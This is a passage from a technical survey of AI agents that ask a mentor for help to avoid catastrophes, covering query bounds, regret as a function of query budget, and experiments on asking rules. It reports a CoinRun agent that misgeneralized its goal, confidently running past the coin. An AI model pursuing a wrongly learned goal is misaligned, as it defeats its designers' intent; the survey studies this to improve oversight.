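*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) drops the assumption of finitely many states. The environment may depend on everything that has happened so far, and the agent may never see the same situation twice. The agent has a list of world-models and a list of mentor-models, and both can be countably infinite. The world-models could, for example, include every environment that a computer program can simulate.

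The agent selects world-models from most to least probable until their combined posterior weight exceeds β. It then picks the plan with the best worst-case value across these models, where values are discounted rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

| World-model | Posterior weight | Value of plan A | Value of plan B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
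| 3 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0 |

With β = 0.95, the agent considers only the first two models. Plan A could be worth as little as 0.2 and plan B is worth 0.6 in both models, so the agent prefers B. With β = 0.98, it also considers the third model, where B is worthless, and switches to A.

To decide whether to ask, the agent calculates three numbers in every round:

- X is the value of following the mentor, according to one mentor-model and one world-model that the agent draws at random from its posterior.
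- Y is the worst-case value of the agent's own best plan.
- Z is random positive noise, for example a uniform draw between 0 and 2.

The agent asks the mentor if X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is 0. In the example, if X is 0.8, it asks with probability 10% at β = 0.95 (Y = 0.6) and 30% at β = 0.98 (Y = 0.2). A more pessimistic agent thus tends to ask more often, though no theorem quantifies the increase.

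Most of these queries help the agent find reward. An agent that always assumes the worst explores little, so it needs the mentor to show it that better plans exist. Queries protect against danger only when Y is 0, meaning that every plan might be worthless.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the query probability goes to zero with probability one. The argument is roughly this:

1. Suppose that, infinitely often, following the mentor is better than the agent's own plan by some fixed margin, according to a pair of models that stays plausible.
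2. The agent then keeps asking with a probability that stays above some positive minimum, so it repeatedly follows the mentor for several rounds in a row.
3. Its predictions about those rounds become accurate. If the mentor's advantage arose within them, even the pessimistic agent would recognize it and adopt the mentor's behavior.
4. The advantage must therefore arise later. The same argument applies to longer and longer stretches and pushes the advantage ever further into the future, where discounting eventually makes it smaller than the margin. This contradicts the first step.
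5. So X eventually exceeds Y by very little, if at all, and Z is rarely small enough to trigger a query. The case Y = 0 occurs only finitely often, because Cohen and Hutter assume that true rewards never fall below some positive minimum.

It follows that the expected number of queries is sublinear, but the proof gives no rate. For example, it would allow an agent to query with probability 1/ln t in round t. That agent would ask about 79,000 times in a million rounds and 51 million times in a billion, so the share of rounds with a query would fall only from 7.9% to 5.1%. Cohen and Hutter would have preferred finite performance bounds but knew of none for agents in such general environments, apart from bounds on prediction error. Ordinary regret bounds are impossible in these environments because of traps.

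The safety theorem applies to any event E that a program can recognize with limited computing resources, such as a particular kind of accident. The designers don't have to describe E, or even think of it. For each such event, there is a "doom model", which is identical to the true environment except that all rewards are 0 forever once E has happened. Until then, the doom model fits the data exactly as well as the truth, so the agent can't rule it out. If β is high enough, the doom model is always among those the agent considers. A plan that would immediately cause E then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent either chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

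The probability that the agent itself ever causes E for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / (prior weight of the doom model)

This bound covers the agent's whole lifetime. If the doom model has a prior weight of one in a million, the agent needs β = 0.99999999 to keep the probability below 1%. The bound is tighter for simple events if the prior favors simple programs, since recognizing a more complicated event takes a longer program.

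The theorem only protects against unprecedented events. If the mentor once causes an accident, the agent may repeat it. The agent is just as unlikely to be the first to cause a welcome event, since the argument doesn't depend on whether the event is bad. Within those limits, the agent can still do better than the mentor. In an example by Cohen and Hutter, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads earns 1 and tails only 0.5. At any level of pessimism, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

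Its main drawback is computation. Cohen and Hutter describe it as an idealized agent that is practical only with very simple lists of models.

### Imitating the mentor's probabilities

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, study an agent that only imitates. It needs no rewards and no world-models, just a list of mentor-models. The environment is as general as before and never resets, and the mentor may act at random. The agent decides when to ask as follows:

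1. It ranks the mentor-models by posterior weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability under any model it has kept.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks the mentor to act.

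Suppose the agent has kept three models of a doctor.

| | Refer | Send home |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Model 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Model 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Lowest | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The agent refers the patient with probability 0.6, sends the patient home with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.3. If model 2 is correct, the overall probability of a referral is 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.84, close to the doctor's 0.8. Randomness in the mentor's behavior doesn't by itself lead to queries. If every model predicts that the doctor refers half of such patients, the agent also refers half and never asks.

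Let θ be the query probability in a round, A the number of actions and w the prior weight of the true mentor-model. Cohen and colleagues prove that

expected sum of θ³ over all rounds ≤ S, where S = A × (24/w + 12) / α³

The cube arises because the agent learns only when it asks. A standard argument shows that the squared disagreement among the kept models has a finite sum over the rounds in which the agent sees the mentor act. The agent sees the mentor act with probability θ, which adds another factor of θ.

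A finite sum of cubes does not mean finitely many queries. If θ were t^(−0.4) in round t, the cubes would have a finite sum, but the agent would ask about 6,600 times in the first million rounds and 26 million times in the first trillion. What does follow is a bound on the expected number of queries in T rounds:

expected queries ≤ T^(2/3) × S^(1/3)

This is below T, and so informative, only if T is greater than S. With two actions and 100 equally likely mentor-models, the values are:

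| α | Chance of ever dropping the true model, at most | Rounds before the query bound is informative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 10% | 5 × 10^12 |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 5 × 10^15 |
| 0.00001 | 0.1% | 5 × 10^18 |

The middle column is α/w. It comes from a general fact about Bayesian updating, which Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem also uses. For any fraction c, the probability that the posterior weight of the truth ever falls to c times its prior weight is at most c. To keep the risk α/w constant, α has to shrink in proportion to w, so S grows like 1/w⁴.

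A training period in which the mentor takes every action can help a lot. If each of the mentor's actions rules out half of the remaining models, 20 actions raise the true model's weight from one in a million to about one half. With w = 0.5 and α = 0.005, the risk of dropping the true model is at most 1%, and the query bound becomes informative after about a billion rounds. Without the training, the same limit on risk would require α = 10^(−8), and the bound would become informative only after about 5 × 10^31 rounds. Training helps much less if many models differ from the mentor only in situations that come up later.

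The bound is also far above the number of queries in a simulation by Cohen and colleagues. Their mentor recommends restaurants to three clients by choosing the values of four yes-or-no features at random, with different probabilities for each client. A client quits on noticing that the recommendations follow the wrong probabilities. The agent had about half a million mentor-models and an α of 10^(−14). In 20 runs of 32,768 rounds each, it asked the mentor an average of 487 times per run, or in 1.5% of rounds, and no client quit. The theorem's bound for this example is about 6 × 10^19 queries if all the models start with equal weight. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether the dependence on α can be improved, so the bound may be this large because of how it was proved, even if the problem requires far fewer queries.

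### How unlikely events stay unlikely

An imitator should not cause events that the mentor would almost never cause. As long as the true model is among those the agent has kept, the agent's own probability of taking an action is at most the mentor's. Querying with probability θ adds θ times the mentor's probability, so the total is at most (1 + θ) times the mentor's. Multiplying over all rounds gives a bound for any sequence of events, which is at most about exp(sum of θ) times as likely as it would be if the mentor were acting. If the query probabilities could never sum to more than 5, no event would become more than about 148 times as likely.

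However, the theorem limits only the expected sum, and a rare bad event could coincide with unusually many queries. Cohen and colleagues account for this. If p is the probability that the event happens under the imitator while the true model stays among those it keeps, and Q is the query bound T^(2/3) × S^(1/3), then

mentor's probability of the event ≥ p × exp(−Q / p^(1/3))

Solving for p gives a bound that shrinks only with the cube of the logarithm of the mentor's probability. The bound assumes that the environment responds to an action the same way whether the imitator or the mentor took it.

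With two actions, w = 0.01, α = 0.001 and a million rounds, Q is about 170 million. The theorem then guarantees a p of at most 1% only if the mentor's probability is below about 10^(−340,000,000). The trivial bound is better here. Since 1 + θ is at most 2, no event becomes more than 2^1,000,000 times as likely, so a mentor's probability of about 10^(−301,000) is enough. As with queries, the theorem improves on the trivial bound only in much longer games.

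A smaller α makes the agent less likely to drop the true model, but it raises Q in proportion to 1/α. If α is ten times smaller, the exponent in the formula is ten times larger, so the mentor's probability has to be far lower for the same guarantee. This is partly because the proof allows for a factor of 2 per round even when the agent asks in every round and so behaves exactly like the mentor.

The theorem is most useful for events that the mentor would never cause. If the mentor's probability of causing an event is zero, then p is also zero, and the agent can cause the event only if it drops the true model, which happens with probability at most α/w. This bound holds for any number of rounds, however bad the event is.

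### Rollouts instead of answers

A helper can also show the agent what would happen if it acted in a certain way. *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard and colleagues, 2019) studies a learner that specifies a policy and asks for a trial run of it, called a rollout, which could come from a simulator, for example. The helper doesn't need to know the right action, but it must be able to try dangerous actions without harming the learner.

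In a large class of environments with irreversible actions, Maillard and colleagues' algorithm needs only on the order of log T simulated steps. Its active regret, as they call it, is of order √T. In small grid worlds, it outperformed two standard algorithms, R-Max and UCRL.

The logarithmic count can't hold for every environment. A corridor of T rooms is a counterexample. Each room has two doors, and a coin toss before the game decides which door leads on and which leads to a trap. The tosses are independent, and one simulated step reveals the toss for at most one room. A learner that guesses in ten rooms survives with probability 1/1,024. To keep its regret sublinear, the learner has to check nearly every room, so the number of simulated steps is linear in T. Asking a mentor about each room would take just as many queries. A logarithmic count is possible only if the learner can reuse what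 it has learned, for instance because it returns to the same rooms.

### Assumptions and guarantees compared

None of the three Bayesian agents takes a query budget B as an input. A designer can influence the number of queries only indirectly, by setting η, β or α, and each of these also changes the safety guarantee.

| Source | Main assumptions | Query claim | Safety claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
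| Kosoy | Finitely many states; N hypotheses, one of them true; a mentor who never enters a trap and sometimes acts optimally | On the order of N^(3/2) × (1 − γ)^(−1/4) delegations in the whole game, except with a small probability if the horizon is long enough | Regret against the best policy of order N^(3/2) × (1 − γ)^(−3/4) |
| Cohen and Hutter | True world-model and mentor-model on the lists; rewards above a positive minimum | Query probability goes to zero, at no known rate | The agent is the first to cause a given event with probability at most (1 − β) / (weight of the doom model) |
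| Cohen and colleagues | True mentor-model on the list; for the safety claim, an environment and a mentor that ignore who chose earlier actions | At most T^(2/3) × S^(1/3) expected queries | Events that are extremely unlikely under the mentor stay unlikely, unless the agent drops the true model |
| Maillard and colleagues | A helper who can try out any policy; a large class of environments with irreversible actions | On the order of log T simulated steps | Active regret of order √T |

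## How the guarantee weakens as the budget shrinks

Plaut and colleagues set the number of queries to a power of the horizon, which for a million rounds means about 31,600 queries in one dimension and 534,000 in ten. In practice the budget is usually fixed first. A hospital, for example, knows how many questions its doctors can answer in a year and wants to know how safe an agent can be with that much help. A formula for this follows from Plaut and colleagues' 2026 theorem, which holds for any number of random checks k and any distance threshold ε, though they don't give the formula themselves.

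### Regret as a function of the budget

The theorem bounds total regret by L × ε × M, where M is an upper bound on the default learner's expected number of mistakes. If all inputs lie within distance D of each other, the expected number of queries is at most on the order of k + M + (D/ε)^n. The derivation below sets D and all constants to 1 and omits the smoothness term 1/σ, so it is a better guide to how the regret bound changes with the query budget than to the bound's actual value.

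1. Spend half of the budget on random checks, so k = B/2. The default learner then makes about (T/B) × d ln B mistakes.
2. Spend the other half on unfamiliar inputs. Then (1/ε)^n = B/2, so ε is about B^(−1/n).
3. Multiply the number of mistakes by the largest loss per mistake, Lε:

regret ≤ L × d × ln B × T / B^(1 + 1/n)

A larger budget B allows more random checks, which reduce the number of mistakes by a factor roughly proportional to B, and a finer memory, which reduces the loss from each mistake by a factor proportional to B^(1/n). Halving the budget therefore makes the bound nearly four times as large in one dimension, but only about twice as large in ten.

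For T = 1,000,000 and L = d = 1, the formula gives these regret bounds:

| Queries B | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 | 0.89 | 49 | 1,200 |
| 10,000 | 0.092 | 9.2 | 370 |
| 100,000 | 0.0012 | 0.36 | 36 |
| 500,000 | 0.00005 | 0.04 | 7 |

If the mentor is perfectly safe, a regret of 0.092 guarantees a 91% chance of survival, and a regret of 9.2 guarantees only a 0.01% chance. Below about 2,800 queries, the formula doesn't apply in any dimension, because each mistaken proposal can trigger a query and the bound on mistakes would exceed the whole budget.

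In n dimensions, the bound is smallest when the agent uses n times as many queries for random checks as for unfamiliar inputs, so an equal split is best only in one dimension. Compared with an equal split, this ratio lowers the bound by 8% for n = 2 and by 35% for n = 10. In ten dimensions, the packing argument allows nearly 1,150 × (D/ε)^10 queries per action, but the constant 1,150 only roughly doubles the regret bound because its tenth root is what enters the bound.

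The formula also improves on the published settings. With 31,600 queries in one dimension, and ignoring logarithmic factors, it gives a regret of 0.001L, compared with 0.03L in the 2026 paper. The published threshold of 0.001 uses about 1,000 queries on unfamiliar inputs, and a finer threshold would add few queries relative to the total.

### The threshold budget

Ignoring the logarithm, the regret bound falls below L once B exceeds

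T^(n/(n+1))

and it goes to zero only if B grows faster than that. For a million rounds, this threshold budget is 1,000 queries in one dimension, 10,000 in two and about 285,000 in ten. As a share of all rounds, it is 0.1%, 1% and 28%. A longer game lowers the share, but slowly in high dimensions. Over a trillion rounds, the agent would still have to ask in 8% of rounds if n = 10.

The logarithm raises these numbers considerably, so the bound reaches L at about 2,800 queries for n = 1 and 49,000 for n = 2. For n = 10 it never reaches L, because the formula gives 3.5L even at B = T. An agent that asks in every round has no regret, so the bound is not useful in ten dimensions at this horizon.

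The same threshold applies when actions have lasting effects, because the bound on lost reward is sublinear only if the bound above goes to zero. With a budget below the threshold, the agent may spend a fixed share of the game in a trap the mentor would have avoided.

### How many rounds a budget covers

Solving the formula for T gives the longest game in which a budget keeps total regret below a chosen limit r:

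T = r × B^(1 + 1/n) / (L × d × ln B)

With r = 0.01, an agent with a perfectly safe mentor survives with a probability of about 99%. For L = d = 1, the covered horizons are:

| Queries B | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 109,000 | 1,090 | 27 |
| 100,000 | 8.7 million | 27,500 | 275 |
| 1,000,000 | 720 million | 724,000 | 2,900 |
| 10,000,000 | 62 billion | 20 million | 31,000 |

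With 10,000 queries in two dimensions (n = 2), the guarantee covers 1,090 rounds. An agent that asked every time would be safe for 10,000 rounds, so the theorem adds nothing at this budget. The guarantee covers more rounds than there are queries only when the budget exceeds about 650 queries for n = 1, 2.1 million for n = 2 and 4 × 10^39 for n = 10.

The covered horizon is inversely proportional to L, so with L = 0.001, 10,000 queries in two dimensions cover about a million rounds. A budget that would be far too small elsewhere can therefore be enough when similar situations carry very similar risks. But the designer has to know L, or at least an upper bound on it, to calculate the horizon.

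Setting the constants to 1 is optimistic. For threshold policies with uniform inputs, the constants in the proof reduce the horizon for 10,000 queries from 109,000 rounds to about 5,900, again fewer rounds than queries. The two halves of the budget account for a factor of about four in this reduction, the separate memory for each action accounts for another factor of two, and the mistake bound accounts for the rest. With these constants, the break-even budget in one dimension is about 17,500 queries, and 100,000 queries cover about 500,000 rounds.

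Starting the agent with a set of recorded decisions, as Plaut and colleagues suggest, would help most when the input space has few dimensions. Suppose an agent with 10,000 queries over a million rounds starts with a million recorded hospital decisions in its memory, spread evenly over the input space. In two dimensions, the threshold ε can then be about 0.001 instead of 0.01, which lowers the regret bound from 9.2L to 0.9L. In ten dimensions, the records only lower ε from 0.40 to 0.25, and the bound falls by less than half. If the default learner also trained on the records, it would make fewer mistakes, which would help in any number of dimensions.

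### What the policy class contributes

The curve depends on the assumption that the mentor's policy is in the class the agent searches. Without that assumption, the default learner's regret bound would limit only how many more mistakes the learner makes than the best policy in the class, not its total number of mistakes.

The assumption also improves the mistake bound itself from the general label-efficient order of T/√B to T/B. With only the weaker bound, the same derivation would give

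regret ≤ L × T / B^(1/2 + 1/n)

without logarithms or the dependence on the class. In one dimension, this still goes to zero if B grows faster than T^(2/3). In two dimensions it equals LT/B, which is at least L for every possible budget. In higher dimensions it is worse still, so no sublinear budget gives subconstant regret for n of 2 or more.

Russo and colleagues prove a bound of order T²/B², which lies between the other two, for answers that arrive before the action. The 2025 algorithm relies on this bound. The table compares the threshold budgets for a million rounds.

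| Bound on mistakes | Threshold budget | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T/B | T^(n/(n+1)) | 1,000 | 10,000 | 285,000 |
| T²/B² | T^(2n/(2n+1)) | 10,000 | 63,000 | 518,000 |
| T/√B | T^(2n/(n+2)) | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 billion |

The last row shows that this method of proof fails with the weaker bound. It doesn't show that every agent would fail.

A mentor outside the class causes a different problem, because even the best available policy then makes mistakes. Let a be the share of rounds in which it differs from the mentor. The standard bound behind the default learner also covers this case. It limits the learner's mistakes to about 1.58 times the best policy's mistakes, plus the usual term for learning. The regret bound therefore gains an extra term of about

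1.58 × a × L × T / B^(1/n)

Random checks can't reduce this term, because training can't make the learner better than the best policy available to it. More queries only reduce the loss from each mistake. Over the 109,000 rounds that 10,000 queries cover in one dimension, the regret bound rises from 0.01 to about 0.027 if a is 0.1%, and to about 0.18 if a is 1%.

If a stays fixed as the game gets longer, the extra term goes to zero only if B^(1/n) grows faster than T, which is impossible because an agent can't ask more than T times. This gives designers a reason to prefer a class that is too large over one that is too small, although the larger class needs more computation. Doubling d doubles the regret bound at any horizon, whereas a class that narrowly excludes the mentor's policy eventually makes the guarantee worthless.

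### When a hard cap runs out

Everything so far concerns an expected budget. With a hard cap, the agent may reach an unfamiliar input and be unable to ask about it. The limit of Lε on the loss from a mistake no longer holds, because it depends on the agent asking whenever the nearest relevant answer is more than ε away. After the cap runs out, a mistake can cause a loss of up to L times the distance to that answer, and if the agent has no stored answer with the proposed action, the mistake can be fatal.

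Suppose L = 1 and the agent has 10,000 queries for a million rounds in one dimension. While it has queries left, each mistake adds at most about 0.0001 to its regret. After it runs out, a single mistake on an input at distance 0.5 from the nearest relevant answer can add 0.5, which is more than five times the regret bound for the entire game.

How likely this is depends on which queries use up the budget:

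- The number of random checks varies by chance, but in a predictable way, since each is an independent coin toss.
- The number of queries about unfamiliar inputs with a correct proposal has a fixed limit in every run, thanks to the packing argument.
- The number of queries triggered by mistaken proposals has a proved limit only on average.

To allow for the randomness of the coin tosses, Russo and colleagues' general proof keeps the expected number of queries below the cap by about √(T ln T / 2), or 2,600 queries for a million rounds. The probability of running out is then at most 1/T. Even if the learner made a mistake in every round whenever it ran out, its expected regret would rise by at most 1.

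An extra regret of 1 is negligible next to √T but too large for a subconstant bound. The effect on survival is much smaller, because the agent's chance of survival falls by at most the probability that it runs out of queries. For a hard cap, the chance of survival is therefore a better measure than expected total regret, which counts every later mistake even though an agent can suffer only one catastrophe.

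The mistaken proposals are harder to plan for. Suppose a learner follows the majority of the remaining experts, starting with 100 experts, one of them perfect, and makes 5,000 random checks in a million rounds. It makes at most 1,200 mistakes on average. That average alone doesn't rule out a 30% chance of 4,000 mistakes. But this learner can detect at most six mistakes, and it detects each one with probability 1/200. To make more than 4,000, it would have to detect no more than five of the first 4,000, when 20 would be typical. The chance of that is below 1 in 10,000, so a moderate reserve is enough for this learner. Plaut and colleagues' default learner has no similar guarantee, but that may be only a gap in the analysis.

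An agent that is about to run out of queries should give up its random checks first. It will make more mistakes without them, but the loss from each is still at most Lε as long as the agent can ask about unfamiliar inputs. Once it has no queries left, it can always copy the stored answer for the nearest input, which limits the loss to L times the distance to that input. This works well if the stored inputs cover the space evenly, but badly if a new kind of input appears late, for example when a clinic that has treated only adults begins to admit children.

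In one dimension, the 2025 bucket algorithm by Plaut and colleagues avoids the problem because its query limit holds in every run and against any adversary. With g initial buckets it makes at most 5g queries, so a cap of 10,000 allows g = 2,000. For thresholds, the stated regret bound is then LT/1,000,000, which reaches 1% after 10,000 rounds if L = 1. This is again no better than asking every time. However, the proof counts boundaries between segments, and a threshold policy has two segments but only one boundary, so the guarantee actually covers 20,000 rounds. Like the general curve, the bound scales as T/B², so ten times the budget covers a hundred times as many rounds.

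### Proved limits and loose bounds

The curve is an upper bound, so a budget below the threshold isn't necessarily too small. Whether it is depends on the policy class.

When the mentor may follow any policy, the lowest regret achievable with B queries in one dimension is known up to a constant factor. An agent that relies only on its memory, with a threshold of 1/B, makes at most B queries and has a regret of at most LT/B. The adversary from the impossibility theorem forces a regret of about LT/(32B). Searching a policy class that contains the mentor's policy lowers the upper bound by a factor of about B/(d ln B).

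For learnable classes with local generalization, Plaut and colleagues prove no lower bound. One follows, however, from their example of the secret section, if wrong actions are only as harmful as local generalization permits:

1. Divide [0,1] into 2B equal sections and pick one in secret. The mentor takes action 1 there and action 0 everywhere else. Inputs are uniform.
2. Let a wrong action inside the secret section cost L times the distance to its nearest edge, and a wrong action outside cost L times the distance to the section.
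3. An agent with at most B queries never asks in the secret section with probability at least 1/2.
4. About T/(2B) inputs fall in that section, and always taking action 0 costs L/(8B) on average for each of them. Guessing action 1 in unexplored sections is worse, because the guess is nearly always wrong and usually far from the secret section.

The expected regret is therefore at least about

LT / (32B²)

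For a million rounds, the lower bound is 3L with 100 queries, 0.03L with 1,000 and 0.0003L with 10,000. The same construction with boxes in n dimensions gives a lower bound of order LT/B^(1+1/n). For these classes, the guarantee therefore weakens at the right rate as the budget shrinks, up to logarithms and factors that depend on n, and no agent can keep its regret bounded if its budget grows more slowly than T^(n/(n+1)). The actual level of regret is much less certain, because at 10,000 queries in one dimension the guarantee, with d = 2 for intervals, is 0.18L, about 600 times the lower bound.

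For thresholds, in contrast, the curve is very loose. With random inputs, a learner that asks only when the remaining policies disagree makes about 28 queries in a million rounds, while the curve requires thousands. Intervals have only a slightly higher VC dimension than thresholds, so the formula gives similar curves for both. But thresholds need far fewer queries, because every answer rules out all cut-offs on one side of the input, whereas a narrow interval can go undetected until an input falls inside it.

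*Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2025) assumes that inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution without gaps or sharp peaks, and that the inputs with the same right answer form a convex region. Its learner stores the expert's answers. If a new input lies between stored inputs with the same answer (in their convex hull), the learner gives that answer, and otherwise it asks. It never makes a mistake, and its number of queries over T inputs in n dimensions is of order (ln T)^n. In one dimension, no learner can do better than this order.

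The secret section doesn't contradict this result, because the region where the mentor takes action 0 surrounds it and so isn't convex. The learner therefore can't infer the mentor's action between two inputs just because the answer at both is 0.

Leaving out constants, the two approaches compare as follows for a million rounds:

| Dimensions n | Threshold budget of the curve | (ln T)^n |
| --- | --- | --- |
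| 1 | 1,000 | 14 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 191 |
| 4 | 63,000 | 36,000 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 503,000 |
| 10 | 285,000 | 250 billion |

Convexity helps a lot when there are few dimensions, but not when there are many. Réveillard and colleagues state that a learner can discover the shape of the regions only if the horizon is at least exponential in the dimension. For games of up to e^n rounds, they assume instead that the inputs form one well-separated cluster for each answer. A learner that estimates the centers of the clusters then has a regret of order A ln A for A equally common answers, regardless of how long the game lasts within that limit. For 100 answers, A ln A is about 460. But this learner guesses, so it can make mistakes, and the regret bound doesn't limit how dangerous any one of them is.

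They also point out that the halving attack forces linear regret on any learner in their model, even in one dimension, because every query adds to the regret and a mistake right next to a boundary adds as much as any other. The bucket algorithm handles the same attack only because it relies on local generalization.

High dimension doesn't by itself require a large budget either. For linear separators through the origin and inputs spread evenly over a sphere, Banerjee and colleagues' method makes no mistakes with n^(3/2) ln T queries, up to a constant, or about 440 for n = 10 and a million rounds. The curve would require at least 285,000. The disagreement coefficient reflects this difference better than the VC dimension, because it is modest for thresholds and these separators but unbounded over the class of intervals.

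## What experiments show about asking less often

Castro and colleagues' simulated forecaster lost little by asking for fewer labels, but it had to choose among only 225 thresholds. Researchers have run similar tests on agents that play video games, control simulated robots or serve customers. They limit how often the agent may ask, or penalize it for each query, and measure its average reward or the share of tasks it completes. None of these experiments measures the kind of catastrophe probability that Plaut and colleagues bound.

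### CoinRun: asking after the mistake

CoinRun is a video game in which the player runs and jumps past monsters to reach a coin worth a reward of 10. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested it on levels where the coin was in a random place. The agent ignored the coin and kept running to the right. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization because the agent learned a wrong goal that matched the intended one only during training.

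The mentor was a second agent, trained on the new levels. Whenever the first agent asked, the mentor chose the action for that one step. Trinh and colleagues didn't charge for queries. They ran each asking rule on 1,000 levels at many settings and compared the rewards of rules that asked equally often. They tested these rules:

- Five rules use the agent's uncertainty about its next action. One of them, for example, asks when even the most likely action has a probability below some threshold.
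- Two rules use Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns what observations look like in training and flags unusual ones. One version looks at the game image, the other at the agent's internal representation of that image.
- The random baseline asks with a fixed probability at every step.

All the rules did better than never asking. The five uncertainty rules were about equally good, but random asking clearly beat them all. The anomaly detector did about as well as random asking when it used the internal representation, and only slightly better than the uncertainty rules when it used the image.

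The uncertainty rules did badly because they asked too late. The agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, where the coin had always been in training, and rarely when it met the coin on the way. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random asking works better because it also brings in the mentor early in the level. An agent that has a 10% chance of asking at each step has an 88% chance of asking at least once in any 20 steps, however confident it is.

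The thresholds are evidence of the same problem. Trinh and colleagues set them so that the agent would ask in a given share of steps on the training levels, for example 20%. On the new levels, the same threshold made it ask in close to 20% of steps, so overall the agent was about as confident while pursuing the wrong goal as it had been in training.

Trinh and colleagues tested how much better an asking rule could be by training two rules directly on the new levels, which is rarely possible in practice. With either rule, the agent did far better than with random asking, and even better than the mentor playing alone. With the rule based on the game image, the agent asked in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. With the rule based only on the agent's internal representation, it asked in 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it. This second rule had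 learned to trigger requests near ledges, where the coin often lay.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal representation probably doesn't include the coin. During training, the agent could ignore the coin because running to the right was enough. If they are right, no rule that relies on this representation can detect that the coin has moved.

### A price for every query

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study than the CoinRun one. It introduces YRC-Bench, a benchmark with 19 environments: three grid mazes, 11 video games and five robot-arm tasks. In each environment, a novice agent can hand control to an expert for any number of steps. The test tasks differ from the training tasks, and the novice has no contact with the expert before the test. Benjamin Plaut, who was lead author on the catastrophe theorems, worked on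 both studies.

For each step the expert controls, Danesh and colleagues subtract α times the expert's average reward per step, and they vary α up to 1. Always asking yields a net reward of about zero at α = 1 and about half of the expert's reward at α = 0.5. Never asking yields the novice's reward whatever α is. If that is 40% of the expert's reward, never asking beats always asking once α exceeds 0.6. A rule's score is the area under its curve of reward against α, so it has to do well over a range of α values.

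The uncertainty rules and Deep SVDD need a threshold, and random asking needs a probability. Danesh and colleagues choose these settings without access to the expert or the test tasks. They train a deliberately weak version of the novice, let it ask the real novice for help in place of the expert on the training tasks, and keep the settings that score best.

No rule came first in more than three of the 19 environments. In several environments, random asking with a tuned probability again beat more elaborate rules. The uncertainty rules clearly outperformed Deep SVDD in ten environments, although Deep SVDD had done better in the CoinRun study.

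The benchmark's oracle is an asking rule trained on the test tasks with the expert present. The other rules often fell far short of it, especially in the video games and robot tasks. To find out why, Danesh and colleagues replaced parts of the method one at a time. Choosing the settings by real test results instead of by rehearsal barely helped in most environments. Scores rose substantially in ten environments when they took the candidate rules from the oracle's training but still chose among them by rehearsal. So the thresholds were mostly well chosen, but a threshold on a single score is too simple a rule.

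*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) states that the best rule would be to ask when the agent's expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus a penalty for asking. Uncertainty is only a rough guide to the difference between the two losses, because an agent may be unsure which of two equally good actions to take, or may face a problem that the expert can't solve either.

### A small language model that can call a better one

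Min, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, studied a small language model that carries out household tasks in a text-based simulation. It has to find objects and bring them to people, who give vague instructions and may move things around. At each step, a helper program can let a better-trained model choose the action. On the harder type of task, the results were:

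| Asking rule | Calls per task | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 0 | 30% |
| At random, in 10% of steps | 1.1 | 47.5% |
| At random, in 30% of steps | 2.9 | 50% |
| When the task looks difficult, strict threshold | 1.0 | 42.5% |
| When the task looks difficult, loose threshold | 1.8 | 42.5% |
| Learned, high price per call | 0.4 | 47.5% |
| Learned, medium price | 1.0 | 62.5% |
| Learned, low price | 2.2 | 60% |
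| Always | 7.8 | 67.5% |

With one call per task, the learned rule achieves 87% of the improvement from always asking, using 13% of the calls. The test set has 40 tasks of this type, so each task changes the score by 2.5 percentage points. At about one call per task, the learned rule leads random asking by six tasks, and the drop from 62.5% to 60% is a single task.

The difficulty rule calls for help when another model estimates a low chance of success. It did worse than random asking here, although the estimates were good at predicting which tasks would fail. Min and colleagues found that the rule kept switching back and forth. After a call improved the situation slightly, the small model took over again at once, but it soon got stuck and needed another call.

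Their learned rule takes into account what happens after a call:

1. The small model attempts the training tasks with calls at random moments, and the researchers record which situation follows which.
2. They set a price per call. For each recorded situation, they calculate whether calling now raises the chance of success by more than the price of the extra calls it leads to.
3. They adjust the price until the expected number of calls fits the budget.
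4. They train the helper to make the same decisions in new situations.

Only the first step requires calls to the better model, so the same data can serve for any budget.

*Learning to Ask* (2026) also trains a small model to call a larger one selectively. After training, the small model called the larger one on about 20% of the problems in MATH500, a set of mathematics questions, and on 85% of the harder problems from the AIME competition. Before training, it had called less often on harder problems.

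### One, two or three questions

In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) limited how many questions eight language models could ask a simulated customer. The tasks came from retail, airline and telecom support and from online shopping. The customer started with a vague request and gave details only when asked. After one, two or three questions, the system blocked any more, except for required ones such as identity checks.

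On a scale from 0 to 100, the average reward was 35.4 without questions and 49.4 with unlimited questions. Budgets of one, two and three questions gave about 42.3, 45.4 and 46.6. The smallest budget kept 86% of the reward earned with unlimited questions, but that figure overstates the benefit of asking once, because the models earned most of the reward without asking. The table shows the share of the gain from unlimited questions that each budget kept.

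| Domain | Questions per task without a limit | Gain from unlimited asking, in points | Kept with 1 question | With 2 | With 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retail | 3.8 | 21.5 | 35% | 56% | 76% |
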